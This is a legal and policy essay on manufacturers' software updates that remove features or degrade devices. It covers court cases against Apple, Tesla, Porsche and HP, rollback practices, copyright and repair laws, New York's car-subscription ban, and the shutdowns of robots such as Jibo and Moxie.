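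Pitts found it equally plausible that Apple thought the benefits of iOS 15 outweighed the slowdown. Apple had also withheld the software from even older models, which made little sense if it wanted to force their owners to upgrade. The plaintiffs amended their complaint to argue that Apple had spared the oldest phones because updates that disabled them completely would have exposed its scheme.

The second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that theory for lack of supporting facts and dismissed the CFAA claim for good. The plaintiffs also cited Apple's earlier slowdown of iPhones with worn batteries as evidence of intent. Pitts thought it was evidence against intent, since preventing shutdowns gives people less reason to replace their phones.

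Under this standard, an update designed to disable something is much easier to challenge than one with a known side effect. In *San Miguel v. HP* (2018), owners adequately alleged that HP had intentionally sent firmware that stopped their printers from accepting other companies' cartridges. The code's purpose was to reject those cartridges. A new operating system that runs badly on an old phone may cause more inconvenience, but the phone's owner has to prove that the manufacturer wanted it to run badly.

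A trespass claim avoids much of this difficulty. Pitts allowed it because, under California law, Apple could be liable if it knew the update would damage the phones and encouraged owners to install it. He also allowed the CDAFA claim, which requires knowledge. Apple argued that disappointed buyers should sue for breach of contract, but Pitts held that the phones' lost value and the owners' repair costs were separate from any broken promise in the software licence.

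*Bowen v. Porsche* concerned intent to access a device. A Porsche owner alleged that a satellite-radio signal during a promotion in May 2020 had made his 2011 Panamera's communications unit restart continually and drain the car's battery. Porsche denied that it could update the units remotely. Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021) reported that a federal court in Georgia required the owner to allege only that the access was not "a careless or inadvertent mistake". The court also found that he had adequately pleaded a loss of more than $5,000 and a digital trespass. *Bowen* doesn't contradict the apparently stricter standard for intent in *Margolis*, because a company can intend to send a signal without intending to break the radio.

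### Whether general terms count as consent

Manufacturers often argue that owners agreed to an update when they bought the device or accepted its terms. Tesla stressed that its customers had bought cars whose software could receive updates. Porsche went further and argued that anyone who bought a car with a satellite antenna had agreed to receive satellite transmissions, including software. The Georgia court would not accept Porsche's argument without evidence. It added that even if buying the antenna showed consent to transmissions in general, that consent might not cover software changes.

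A manufacturer can cite a licence agreement as more definite evidence of consent, but courts have still looked at what the agreement disclosed. Internet Cases, a law blog, described a suit over an update that bricked Sony's Dash, an internet-connected tabletop screen. The court held that the owner's acceptance of the licence did not by itself amount to agreeing that Sony could make the device useless.

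In *Margolis*, Apple relied on a warning in its licence that iOS 15 might affect the "availability and usability" of Apple products. Pitts found this too general to disclose the particular problems the owners described. He made that ruling under state consumer-protection laws, but his earlier CFAA ruling had also required "specific and adequate disclosure" before voluntary installation could authorise damage.

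The courts didn't require manufacturers to ask users about every effect of an update. A large update may have thousands of small effects, and the practical argument for general consent is that no manufacturer can ask about each one. But Apple allegedly knew more than its customers about how iOS 15 performed on an iPhone 7, because it had test results that they could not see. A sentence about slower performance would have told them far more than a licence that covers almost any possible change.

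A specific warning can defeat a claim. In *Parziale v. HP, Inc* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an HP customer named Parziale sued over rejected cartridges. His suit survived HP's first motion to dismiss, but after he amended his complaint, HP argued that his new allegations undermined his own case, and the judge agreed. According to a post on LexBlog, HP's store page clearly warned that cartridges from other companies might stop working after an update, and Parziale had expressly relied on that notice.

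That result is fair to a buyer who read the warning and could have chosen another printer. But it offers little protection to someone who wants to keep using a printer they already own, because the court in effect treated notice before the sale as consent to later changes, with no further chance to refuse. A manufacturer could use the same approach to reserve a right to disable almost anything, if it described the restriction clearly enough.

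In two older cases, courts gave more weight to the owner's agreement to install an update. In *McCarthy v. Toyota* (2019), a California court dismissed a trespass claim over updates that allegedly made cars sluggish and less fuel-efficient, because the owners had consented and had not alleged that Toyota designed the updates to cause the problems. In litigation over updates that disabled unlocked iPhones, a court held in 2008 that Apple's ambiguous warning did not amount to consent. In 2010, it wrote that voluntary installation weighed against both the trespass and CFAA claims, though it later vacated part of that decision on other grounds.

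The more recent distinction between access and damage seems better because an owner's consent to bug fixes doesn't count as consent to lose a function. Manufacturers can still obtain consent to that loss by giving a specific warning.

### Arbitration, class actions and settlements

An owner with a good claim may never get to argue it in court if they have agreed to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge. Two of the four original plaintiffs in *Bui-Ford*, Igor Kravchenko and Micah Siegal, had agreed to arbitrate disputes with Tesla individually. Tesla asked the court to enforce those agreements, and neither man was a plaintiff in the amended complaint. The remaining plaintiffs, Bui-Ford and Butler, had bought their cars used from sellers other than Tesla.

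Tesla also argued that arbitration agreements covered most of the people the owners wanted to represent. Tigar declined to remove the class allegations so early, but he did not approve a class. In *Matsko v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2023), a separate case about Tesla's driver-assistance features, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the claims of most plaintiffs to arbitration and allowed one owner, LoSavio, to file an amended complaint in court.

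Porsche settled *Bowen* after failing to get it dismissed. Under terms proposed in January 2023, the company would pay up to $7,500 for repairs to each affected car, reimburse owners who had already paid for repairs, and give others up to a year to have the work done. The terms covered owners across the United States, whether or not they had sued.

Mealey's *Tesla Owners’ Automatic Software Updates Case Dismissed After Settlement* (2025) reported that a judge dismissed the case in May 2025 after Tesla and the named plaintiffs settled their individual claims. No court decided whether the updates had damaged the batteries or whether Tesla had intended the damage. Other Tesla owners received nothing from the settlement. Because the court had never certified a class, they could still bring their own claims, subject to time limits and any arbitration agreement they had signed.

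## Getting the old behaviour back: reversals, repair law and owners' own changes

David Bui-Ford alleged that a $500 software reset restored his Tesla's range, but owners who regret an update usually have to persuade the manufacturer to reverse it. If that fails, they can try to change the software themselves, which is easier and more clearly legal for some devices than for others.

### Rollback and behavioural restoration

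Suppose version 7 of a speaker's firmware closes a security hole and removes the sleep timer. An owner can reinstall version 6, which is called a rollback, but this brings back the hole along with the timer. The manufacturer can instead release version 8 with both the timer and the security fix, which is called a behavioural restoration.

Restoring the old behaviour in a new release avoids the main security objection to letting owners go back to an old version. It also works with anti-rollback protection, because a device that rejects version 6 as too old will accept version 8. But it takes longer, and the new release may have faults of its own.

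Neither method is safe if the old behaviour caused the problem. If a battery overheats when fully charged, any version that allows a full charge again will bring back the hazard.

### Xiaomi's power limit

In spring 2025, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi began sending version 1.7.0 of its software to the SU7 Ultra, an electric car with 1,548 horsepower. The update limited the car to about 900 horsepower until its owner set a fast enough lap on a racetrack. CarExpert reported that only tracks approved by Xiaomi would count and that the car's telemetry would confirm the time. The update also made drivers wait a minute before using launch control, which the car needed to reach 100 km/h in 1.98 seconds.

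Xiaomi defended the limit on safety grounds, saying it had designed the full power for circuits, with suitable tyres and preparation. That concern is reasonable, but Xiaomi knew how powerful the car was when it sold it and could have imposed the lap test then. Dao Insights quoted one commenter who complained that many people had bought the car for its horsepower, only for Xiaomi to limit it right after delivery. The anger was mainly about Xiaomi deciding this without owners' consent.

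On 7 May, Xiaomi suspended the update and apologised for not fully consulting owners, in a statement reproduced in *Top Trending Topic! Xiaomi EV Issues Apology Late at Night* (2025). For the "small number" of cars that already had version 1.7.0, it promised a fix in the next version, which would take four to eight weeks to develop and test.

Owners who had delayed the update therefore kept their full power, while those who had installed it promptly had to wait for new software to restore it. Xiaomi did not offer them the previous version in the meantime. *The Xiaomi SU7 Lost 600 HP In A Software Update* (Stumpf, 2025) described the change as reversed, but the article appeared on the day of the announcement, so it confirms only that Xiaomi had changed its mind, not that the new software reached the cars.

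Xiaomi could also have kept some of the safety benefit in a new version, for example by leaving the limit on by default and letting owners lift it after reading a warning.

### Google's speaker groups

Google took much longer to restore group volume control on its smart speakers because its dispute was with a competitor. It removed the feature in late 2021 and early 2022, after the US International Trade Commission found that Google's products infringed patents held by the speaker maker Sonos. In a notice on its support forum, Google told owners that they would have to adjust the volume of each speaker individually, and that their phones' volume buttons would no longer work for a group.

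In 2023, Google also stopped certain devices from belonging to more than one speaker group, a restriction that lasted about a month. Gizmodo reported that Google lifted it in October, days after a federal judge ruled against Sonos in a related case.

Group volume control did not return until May 2024. Owners could at first use it only through the Android version of Google's app or by voice, according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Google Home App is Adding Back Group Speaker Controls*. Google promised to add it to phone lock screens and smart displays later. CE Pro's *Google Home Re-Adds Simultaneous Control for Multiple Speakers* (2024) linked its return to the judge's decision, which had overturned a $32.5 million jury verdict for Sonos. The decision may have played a part, but the seven-month gap suggests it wasn't the whole explanation, especially as Google had restored the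 other feature within days.

Owners of Google's speakers lost the control for more than two years because of a lawsuit they had no part in. A rollback might not have helped them, since Google had changed its app and voice assistant as well as the speakers. Complaints worked on Xiaomi because it was free to reverse its decision, whereas Google would have risked breaking the law by restoring the feature while the patent ruling still applied.

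### The Pixel 4a and its missing downloads

In January 2025, Google sent an automatic update to the Pixel 4a, a 2020 phone it had already stopped supporting. 9to5Google's *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch* (2025) quoted Google's admission that the update "reduces available battery capacity and impacts charging performance". The German technology site heise online found that the loss of capacity was greater than people had suspected. Its article *Google Pixel 4a* also noted that Google had not explained the fault, and that no large user community had reported batteries swelling or becoming very hot. Google later said the update reduced a risk of overheating, which could cause a fire or burns.

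Owners who wanted their battery life back looked for older software on Google's developer website. Around 22 January, Google removed every version for the Pixel 4a except the new one. Android Authority reported that the site had offered almost three years of releases for this phone, and that Google normally keeps old software available for nearly all its recent devices.

A phone can still accept software after its download is removed, unless the phone's anti-rollback counter has been raised to block it. An owner with a saved copy might still have been able to install it, but few people keep one. Google acted earlier with its next battery problem, removing the Pixel 6a's software downloads in July 2025 before it sent out a mandatory update that limited the battery, according to 9to5Google's *Google removes Pixel 6a factory images prior to mandatory battery update*.

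Google offered Pixel 4a owners compensation instead of a reversal. Android Central's *Google Pixel 4a's old firmware is gone* reported that they could choose a free battery replacement, $50 in cash or $100 towards a new Pixel. Android Authority warned that Google's policy was to fix all the damage it found, so an owner who chose the free battery might be quoted $270 plus tax for a refurbished replacement phone if the old one had other faults.

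Google had a good reason not to help people reinstall software that might let a battery catch fire. But it removed the downloads for every Pixel 4a, and not all of them had the fault. Owners of unaffected phones lost a way to restore the old software, even though doing so posed no special danger to them. Google also failed to explain the hazard at the start, which gave people less reason to leave the battery limit in place.

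### Why Sonos would not bring back its old app

When Sonos replaced its phone app in May 2024, many customers missed functions from the old one and asked for it back. The chief executive, Patrick Spence, at first hoped to release it again. In August he announced on Reddit that Sonos had decided against it because tests showed that the old app would make the problems worse.

He explained that the app was only one part of the system. Sonos had also changed the software on its speakers and on its own servers, and the old app no longer worked well with either. For a real rollback, Sonos would have had to reverse all three together, including for customers who were happy with the new version.

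Sonos's explanation is plausible, although customers couldn't check those tests and the company also had a commercial reason to avoid maintaining two apps. It chose behavioural restoration, adding the missing functions to the new app over several months. Customers got many of them back, but they had to wait, and Sonos decided the order.

Sonos might have avoided the problem by keeping its servers compatible with the old app until the new one could do the same things. Once a manufacturer changes its servers, the old software may no longer work, even for an owner who has a perfect copy.

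### How HP's updates reject other companies' cartridges

Updates can also undo a repair or stop an owner from using another company's supplies. HP's ink and toner cartridges have a chip that the printer checks before printing. Other manufacturers make cheaper cartridges with chips that pass the check. HP's Dynamic Security feature lets the company change the check through firmware updates, so a cartridge that worked before an update may fail after it.

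In September 2016, several HP OfficeJet models began rejecting other companies' cartridges. Many printers did so on the same day, apparently because HP had sent out the cartridge check months earlier with a built-in start date. After protests, HP apologised for communicating poorly and released optional firmware that removed the check.

The firmware restored the old behaviour, but it was a weak remedy because owners had to learn that it existed and install it themselves, while the check had arrived automatically. HP also kept using Dynamic Security on other printers. In 2020, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, fined HP €10 million, partly for failing to tell buyers clearly about the limits on cartridges. American courts have allowed some owners' claims over rejected cartridges and dismissed others where HP had given a clear warning before the sale.

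HP has argued that the check protects its intellectual property and that a malicious chip could attack the printer. If there is a security flaw in how a printer reads chips, HP should fix it, but it could do so without rejecting every chip from other companies.

Cartridge makers can respond to an update by designing a new chip, but HP can then send another update. The owner may be left with cartridges that the printer no longer accepts. A phone maker could use the same method to reject a replacement screen or battery that an independent shop fitted months earlier.

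### No law guarantees the previous version

No statute in the European Union or the United States gives owners a general right to the previous version of a device's software. Manufacturers can choose to offer it, as OnePlus did with its downgrade packages. Several laws come close to creating such a right.

UN Regulation No. 156 provides for a return to the previous version only after a failed update. A phone maker can meet its EU duty to restore lost performance by releasing a new version.

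The Cyber Resilience Act allows, but doesn't require, manufacturers to keep public archives of old software if they warn users about the risks of unsupported versions. However, from December 2027, manufacturers must keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. This could make it harder for a company to empty its download page as Google did. But the act doesn't require a device to accept an old update after its owner has installed a newer one.

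EU contract law gives companies an incentive to keep the old version available. Under Directive 2019/770, which covers digital content and services, a consumer can end the contract if a change makes the product worse in more than a minor way. The company can prevent this by letting the consumer keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, as long as that version still conforms to the contract. The directive generally leaves software built into a device to the EU's law on the sale of goods.

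Lawmakers have good reasons not to require permanent access to every old version. Some contain serious flaws, and manufacturers would have to keep their servers working with all of them. A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems, for instance by requiring manufacturers to allow a rollback for 30 days. If the old version had a known safety or security defect, the manufacturer would instead have to offer to restore the old behaviour without reinstalling that version. Android's two slots already provide the technical basis for the rollback.

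### Unlocked phones and paid reversals

Some owners don't wait for the manufacturer to reverse an update. Android Authority reported that after the Pixel 4a update, informed users blocked their phones' connections to Google's update servers. Others installed older builds of LineageOS, a free version of Android that volunteers maintain, to regain their battery capacity.

Installing independent software normally requires unlocking the bootloader, which erases the phone's data. Returning to the official software with a Google factory image erases everything again. An unlocked phone is also easier to tamper with, and some banking apps won't run on it. Many manufacturers, including Apple, don't offer an unlocking option.

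Independent software can give owners what a manufacturer refuses to provide. LineageOS, for example, can combine an old feature with recent security fixes. But its volunteer developers may not know why the manufacturer made a change. Someone who removed the Pixel 4a's battery limit before Google explained it might have unknowingly brought back a fire risk for everyone in the building.

Other owners pay a specialist, as Bui-Ford did. This can cost far less than a new battery, but the owner has to trust the shop's software and its judgement about the battery. The manufacturer's next update may bring the limit back unless the owner also blocks later updates. If the shop has to defeat a software lock, American copyright law may apply.

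### What section 1201 allows

Section 1201 of the US copyright act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to protect films, music and software from piracy. Because firmware is usually a copyrighted work, the ban can also cover a lock on the software in a car or speaker. An owner can break the law by bypassing the lock, even without copying or sharing the software.

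Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. The current set dates from October 2024, and it covers devices differently:

- **Phones and voice assistants:** owners may bypass a lock to run other lawfully obtained applications or to remove software.
- **Cars, boats and farm vehicles:** people may bypass a lock for diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification" of a function, but not to reach programs that come through a separate subscription.
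- **Other consumer devices:** people may bypass a lock for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, but not for modification. On game consoles, this covers only repairs to the disc drive.

The difference between repair and modification matters a great deal after an unwanted update. A car owner who wants to remove a power limit can call the removal a lawful modification without showing that anything is broken, while the owner of a printer or robot vacuum has to argue that reversing the update is a repair.

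The exemption defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications "and any changes to those specifications authorized for that device". An owner can argue that removing an update is repair because it restores the original specifications. The manufacturer can reply that it authorised the change by releasing the update. When an update has disabled a function, the owner's reading fits the ordinary meaning of repair better, but the words about authorised changes give the manufacturer a serious argument.

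Even a clear exemption covers only the act of bypassing a lock. Section 1201 separately bans making or selling tools and services designed mainly for that purpose, and the Librarian has no power to lift that ban. Owners may therefore be allowed to bypass a lock but not know how. The exemptions no longer require owners to do the work themselves, but the Copyright Office has not promised that a paid service would be legal. A shop that charges to reverse updates takes a greater legal risk than its customers.

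Section 1201 has been less useful to printer companies than they hoped. In 2004, a federal appeals court lifted an order that Lexmark had won against a company whose chips let other manufacturers' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. The ruling made it harder to use copyright law against compatible chips, but it didn't stop printer makers from sending firmware that rejects them.

An exemption also doesn't force manufacturers to unlock a bootloader or sign an old version, and vehicle owners must still comply with safety and emissions rules.

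### What the EU repair directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) requires manufacturers to repair certain products at the consumer's request, even after the seller's legal responsibility for defects has ended. Member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026. Manufacturers must do the work within a reasonable time, free or for a reasonable price, unless repair is impossible. They can't refuse just because someone else has repaired the product before.

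Article 5(6) is the most relevant provision for updates. It prohibits contract terms and "hardware or software techniques that impede the repair" of covered products, unless legitimate and objective factors justify them. In particular, manufacturers may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet safety and other legal requirements.

If an update made a phone reject a safe, compatible screen fitted by an independent shop, the manufacturer would probably break Article 5(6) unless it could justify the rejection. The directive gives intellectual property as only one example of a possible justification, so the manufacturer could also cite security. A court would then have to decide whether the manufacturer needed to block the whole screen or could, for example, have disabled only a fingerprint reader it couldn't verify.

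These duties apply only to listed products, which include phones, tablets, televisions, washing machines, dishwashers, fridges, vacuum cleaners, and goods with batteries for light transport, such as e-bikes. Domestic space heaters joined the list on 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. Cars, printers and smart speakers are not on the list. Of the disputes over Xiaomi, Google's speakers, the Pixel 4a, Sonos and HP, only the Pixel 4a dispute involved a listed product.

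A Pixel owner would still have had trouble using the directive to get the old software back. The duty to repair applies to a defect, and Google could argue that the defect was in the battery and that the update made the battery safer. Google could meet the duty by replacing the battery. The owner could claim that removing the downloads impeded repair, but Google would have a strong safety justification, at least for phones with the fault.

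The directive is more useful for keeping a repaired device working than for reversing an unwanted update. An owner whose phone becomes slower but still works may not have a defect that the manufacturer must repair. The separate duty to restore performance after a functionality update is more likely to help that owner.

Enforcement may also be a problem. *One Year Into EU Ecodesign Rules* (Opsomer, 2026) reported that 80% of smartphones still lacked repair information that manufacturers have had to publish since June 2025. Opsomer represents iFixit, which has an interest in the subject because it sells parts and campaigns for easier repair. Even so, publishing information is one of the simpler duties, and widespread failure to do it is a bad sign for compliance with harder ones.

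### Software access for independent car mechanics

Separate EU rules for cars require manufacturers to share repair information with independent businesses. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) updated these rules from 23 June 2026. Carmakers must provide the information a mechanic needs to tell whether a repair requires a software update and which update is correct for each component. If finding the correct version requires a connection to the carmaker's servers, the carmaker doesn't have to publish that information on its website.

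The regulation also requires carmakers to open the connections their own repairers use, including remote ones, and to let independent repairers reprogram control units under the same conditions as authorised dealers. Carmakers will have extra time to prepare for the reprogramming requirements.

None of this gives a mechanic the right to install whichever version the customer prefers. The carmaker decides which software is correct, and after an update that will normally be the newest version. If an authorised dealer can't return a car to last month's software, the regulation doesn't entitle an independent garage to do so. It will help a driver who needs software to make a new part work, but probably not one who wants to reverse a power limit.

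Carmakers also gain some control over this access. EU law previously prevented them from adding their own cybersecurity conditions, but they may now require diagnostic tools and mechanics to identify themselves, keep records of access and, in specific cases, insist on a connection to their servers. These conditions are reasonable because anyone who can reprogram brakes could also sabotage them. But a garage that needs the carmaker's server to complete a repair depends on a competitor's system.

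The regulation limits that dependence. Conditions on access must be necessary and proportionate. Carmakers must receive repairers' details under pseudonyms, so that carmakers can't easily use those details to compete. After a security incident or serious abuse, a carmaker may suspend a repairer's access only temporarily and under the control of the authority that approves vehicles.

### Repair laws in 13 US states

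The United States has no general federal right to repair. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey, counted 13 states with repair laws in July 2026, up from seven in September 2024. Most of these laws cover only some kinds of product.

| Products | States with a repair law |
|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kansas, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Texas, Washington |
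| Cars | Maine, Massachusetts |
| Powered wheelchairs and other mobility devices | Colorado, Maryland, Nevada, Washington |
| Farm equipment | Colorado |

Electronics repair laws generally require manufacturers to provide parts, tools and documentation on fair and reasonable terms. In Kansas, for example, independent repairers must get the same materials as authorised ones. This equal-access rule covers a tool for reinstalling earlier firmware if authorised repairers have one, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to release a tool it gives to nobody.

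Oregon and Washington go further by banning parts pairing, which uses software to tie a part to one device. Washington's law prohibits manufacturers from using it to block a working replacement part, reduce the product's functions or show misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss. An update that disabled part of a phone because its screen had been replaced could break this rule, though the law has a limited exception for stand-alone fingerprint readers and similar components.

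HP's cartridges are a harder case. An owner could argue that a cartridge is a replacement part that the printer rejects for no good reason. HP could answer that ink is a consumable, so replacing an empty cartridge isn't a repair. The owner's argument is sensible, because a printer can't print without a working cartridge, but lawmakers wrote these bans with repairs in mind.

Most state electronics repair laws exclude motor vehicles, so they wouldn't have helped Tesla owners whose range had fallen. The car repair laws in Maine and Massachusetts provide access to diagnostic systems, which could help an independent mechanic find out what an update had done. Carmakers have challenged the Massachusetts law since 2020. A federal judge dismissed their remaining claims in February 2025, and their appeal was still pending in July 2026.

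Owners often can't enforce these rights themselves, because most of the newer laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general. In Maine, however, private plaintiffs can claim $10,000 or three times their damages, whichever is greater. Kansas and Texas let manufacturers offer a refund or replacement product instead of repair materials. An owner whose speaker lost a feature might welcome a refund, but not if every comparable speaker on sale lacked it too.

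Competition law may do more for some owners. In July 2026, the tractor maker Deere & Company agreed to open its repair system to farmers and independent technicians under a ten-year settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. In May, a House committee approved a bill that would let the commission enforce the car industry's existing repair agreements. These measures could give more people access to repair software, but manufacturers would still decide which versions to release.

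### New York's limits on car subscriptions

New York has a law against another use of software control, in which carmakers charge a recurring fee to keep a factory-installed feature switched on. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 23 November 2026. *New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features* (2026) reported that, under the enacted text, the law takes effect 90 days later, on 21 February 2027, although the governor's announcement gave 27 February.

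Carmakers and dealers in New York may not offer subscriptions for features, such as heated seats, that meet two conditions. The car must already have had the necessary hardware when the customer bought or leased it, and the feature must work after activation without continuing cost to, or support from, the manufacturer, dealer or another company. Rivers (2026), in *New York Just Restricted Subscriptions For Features Already Built Into Your Car*, notes that BMW once sold subscriptions for heated seats, heated steering wheels and active suspension but abandoned the policy after a backlash.

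The bill's broad exemptions cover navigation updates, entertainment systems, satellite radio, in-car Wi-Fi, roadside assistance and services that need a data network. Driver assistance that depends on software is also exempt, although the bill's sponsors had listed hands-free driving among the subscriptions they objected to (TechSpot, *New York is ending car features locked behind subscriptions*, 2026). As more functions run on a car's central computer, manufacturers will find it easier to argue that a feature is exempt.

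The law also applies only to recurring payments. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9348A* (2026) defines a subscription service by its weekly, monthly, annual or other repeated charge. A carmaker could therefore charge one large fee to switch on a heated seat. Tesla's old offer to unlock more of the battery for thousands of dollars would fall outside the ban for the same reason, whether or not extra range counts as a "convenience or safety function".

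The New York law also doesn't stop a manufacturer from removing a feature. Xiaomi charged no subscription for the power it took away, so the law would not help a New York driver in the same position. Its only rule specifically about updates bars carmakers from charging for an update that fixes a safety defect they must repair free under federal rules.

Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $250 per point of sale. TechSpot noted that the bill doesn't define "point of sale" or specify how to count violations. If New York's Department of State counts every car sold with an unlawful offer, the total could be large for a popular model. If it counts each dealership once, a carmaker might earn back the penalty from a few subscribers.

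## When functions or whole devices stop working: robots, home devices and contract remedies

New York's subscription law covers only features that keep working without the carmaker's help. Many robots and home devices would not meet that condition because they depend on the manufacturer's servers, its phone app or an account with the company. When the manufacturer withdraws one of these, a function can disappear even though the hardware still works.

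If a company shuts down the server that interprets a robot's spoken commands, the robot stops responding to them. If it withdraws an app, owners may have no other way to change a schedule or connect the device to a new Wi-Fi network. Some devices won't run without an account in good standing. Parents who bought Moxie, a talking robot for children, could withdraw their consent to data collection, but Mozilla's *moxie robot* noted that this would make the robot inoperable.

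### Jibo, Moxie and Astro

Jibo was a tabletop robot that recognised faces, leaned in to answer questions and purred when someone petted its head. It listed for $899, and its first backers received theirs in September 2017, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Just over a year later, Jibo's maker closed and sold its technology to the investment firm SQN Venture Partners. SQN kept the servers on, but updates and bug fixes stopped and the servers began to malfunction, according to Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*.

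In March 2019, Jibo robots told their owners that the robots' servers "are going to be turned off soon" and thanked them for having Jibo around, in a message quoted by The Robot Report. The Verge Today reported that nearly three months later the robots were working much as before, and owners had heard nothing from SQN or from Jibo's founder, Cynthia Breazeal. Owners therefore still had no shutdown date, no offer of a refund and no explanation of what would happen to their data.

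Jibo's servers kept running after the robot's farewell. A thread on a computer security forum, *Social robot Jibo does one last dance before its servers shut down*, records the news in July 2020 that another company, NTT Disruption, was keeping Jibo running. The rescue didn't last. An editor's note to a reprint of DeGeurin's *‘I love you… goodbye’* (2024) cites a blog post in which Christoph Bartneck of the University of Canterbury describes Jibo as "dead (again)".

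Moxie's owners had less warning. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that Embodied, which sold the robot for $799 to families with children aged 5 to 10, announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days. A lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied said that its terms allowed it to end the service without notice and that it was giving some as a courtesy. The company had advertised its *Moxie Rental* with a "lifetime family membership".

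Embodied offered no refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Embodied promised to delete all personal data when it dissolved, but if a buyer took over the company, the data would go to the buyer. Parents couldn't know whether records of their children's conversations would be deleted or transferred.

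In the FAQ, Embodied also said Moxie could not run without the company's servers because the services "cannot be replicated locally". But within weeks, on 20 December, it announced a plan for OpenMoxie, a program that would run on a computer in the owner's home and handle the robot's basic functions, according to AppleInsider's *moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*. The program was available before the servers closed at the end of January 2025.

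To use OpenMoxie, owners first had to install one last over-the-air update while Embodied's servers were still running. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that cloud-supported robots without the update would stop working after the closure. Owners who put off Xiaomi's update avoided the limit on their car's power, but a family that left Moxie in a cupboard over the holidays could lose the use of the robot permanently. Embodied provided no customer support or warranty for OpenMoxie and referred questions to Reddit.

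Setting up OpenMoxie involves typing commands into a terminal and creating an account with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. So the first FAQ answer was partly right. Volunteers could replace Embodied's server with a home computer, but Moxie's open-ended conversation still depended on a large company's AI model, and the owner now had to arrange access to it.

A company called Moxie Robots later announced on its website that it had acquired the rights to the robot and was reactivating existing ones for $39 a month or $348 a year. The company disclaims Embodied's liabilities. It received none of the old data, so a reactivated Moxie has no record of the child. About 5% of robots missed an update in 2022 and can't be reactivated in the normal way. Their owners can open the robot and install new software by hand, or buy another for $499.

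Amazon closed Astro for Business, a security robot for workplaces, far more generously. It launched the $2,350 robot in November 2023 and announced on 3 July 2024 that the robots would stop working on 25 September, 12 weeks later. Xataka On's *Amazon Used to Sell Its Astro Robots to Companies for $2,350* reported that Amazon promised a full refund and a $300 credit. Amazon also refunded unused subscription fees. It would delete personal data from each robot, but patrol recordings would stay in the customer's Ring app until their storage period ran out, according to an e-mail that GeekWire quoted.

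Nothing on the robot would work after that date. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Amazon wanted to concentrate on home robots. Amazon invited business customers to join the programme for the home version of Astro, but it did not offer to convert the robots they already had and recommended recycling them. The customers lost little money, but Amazon turned working machines less than a year old into waste.

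These differences came more from the companies' finances than from the law. Amazon could afford refunds for a small, failed product. Embodied couldn't, and even with a firm legal right to a refund, its customers would have had to wait for payment along with its other creditors.

More robot makers have failed since. Aldebaran, which made the humanoid robots NAO and Pepper, collapsed in June 2025. Aaron (2025), in *What Happens When Robots Die?*, thought it was too early to tell what support the schools and businesses using them would get. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy that December, and its Chinese manufacturer acquired it, according to Semafor's *irobot founder faces chinese market again*. Fortune reassured owners in a headline that their vacuums "should still work". A robot that mainly cleans floors can survive its maker's bankruptcy much more easily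 than one whose main function is conversation.

### The Nest thermostats

Google, though not in financial trouble, announced in April 2025 that it would end connected features on the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat. From 25 October, owners could no longer check or control these thermostats from a phone. They also lost notifications, voice control through other companies' assistants, and Home/Away Assist, which adjusted the temperature based on where the owner's phone was. Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control* listed these losses. Owners can still set the temperature by hand.

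George Tsourdinis, who bought a first-generation Nest at Home Depot in 2011, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 2 March 2026. KalielGold's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by Tsourdinis's lawyers, alleges that Google never warned buyers that it could remove the features, gave no refunds and cut off the old thermostats to push people into buying new ones. Its seven claims are breach of contract, including the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract; consumer fraud under Illinois law; three separate claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, for unfair, fraudulent and unlawful business practices; misrepresentation under another California statute; and violation of the CFAA, the computer intrusion law. In April 2026, ClassAction.org's *Nest Lawsuit Alleges Google Unfairly ‘Bricked’ First-, Second-Gen Learning Thermostats*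 (2026) still described the case as a proposed class action, with no ruling on whether Google had done anything wrong.

The complaint's best evidence is a blog post from October 2012, which mentions "our promise to our customers to keep improving their Nest". But Tsourdinis bought the thermostat a year earlier, so the post can't have influenced the purchase, although it refers to an earlier promise. The complaint also treats Google as the company that launched the thermostat, although Nest was independent until Google bought it in 2014.

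Google's strongest defence is probably that Tsourdinis had the connected features for about 14 years, and it's hard to argue that a buyer in 2011 paid for more than that. The answer in the complaint is that a thermostat's hardware lasts longer. That may be true, but that reasoning leads to a duty with no end date, and a court might prefer to ask how long a reasonable buyer would expect an app to work.

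The CFAA claim looks weak. The complaint puts the total damage at more than $5 million but doesn't describe anyone paying to investigate or restore a thermostat. Under Judge Tigar's approach in the Tesla battery case, lost value alone would not count as a loss. If Google only stopped its own servers from responding, it may not have accessed the thermostats or sent them any code either, though the complaint alleges that it removed their Wi-Fi connectivity.

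### What the Portal and Fire TV cases add

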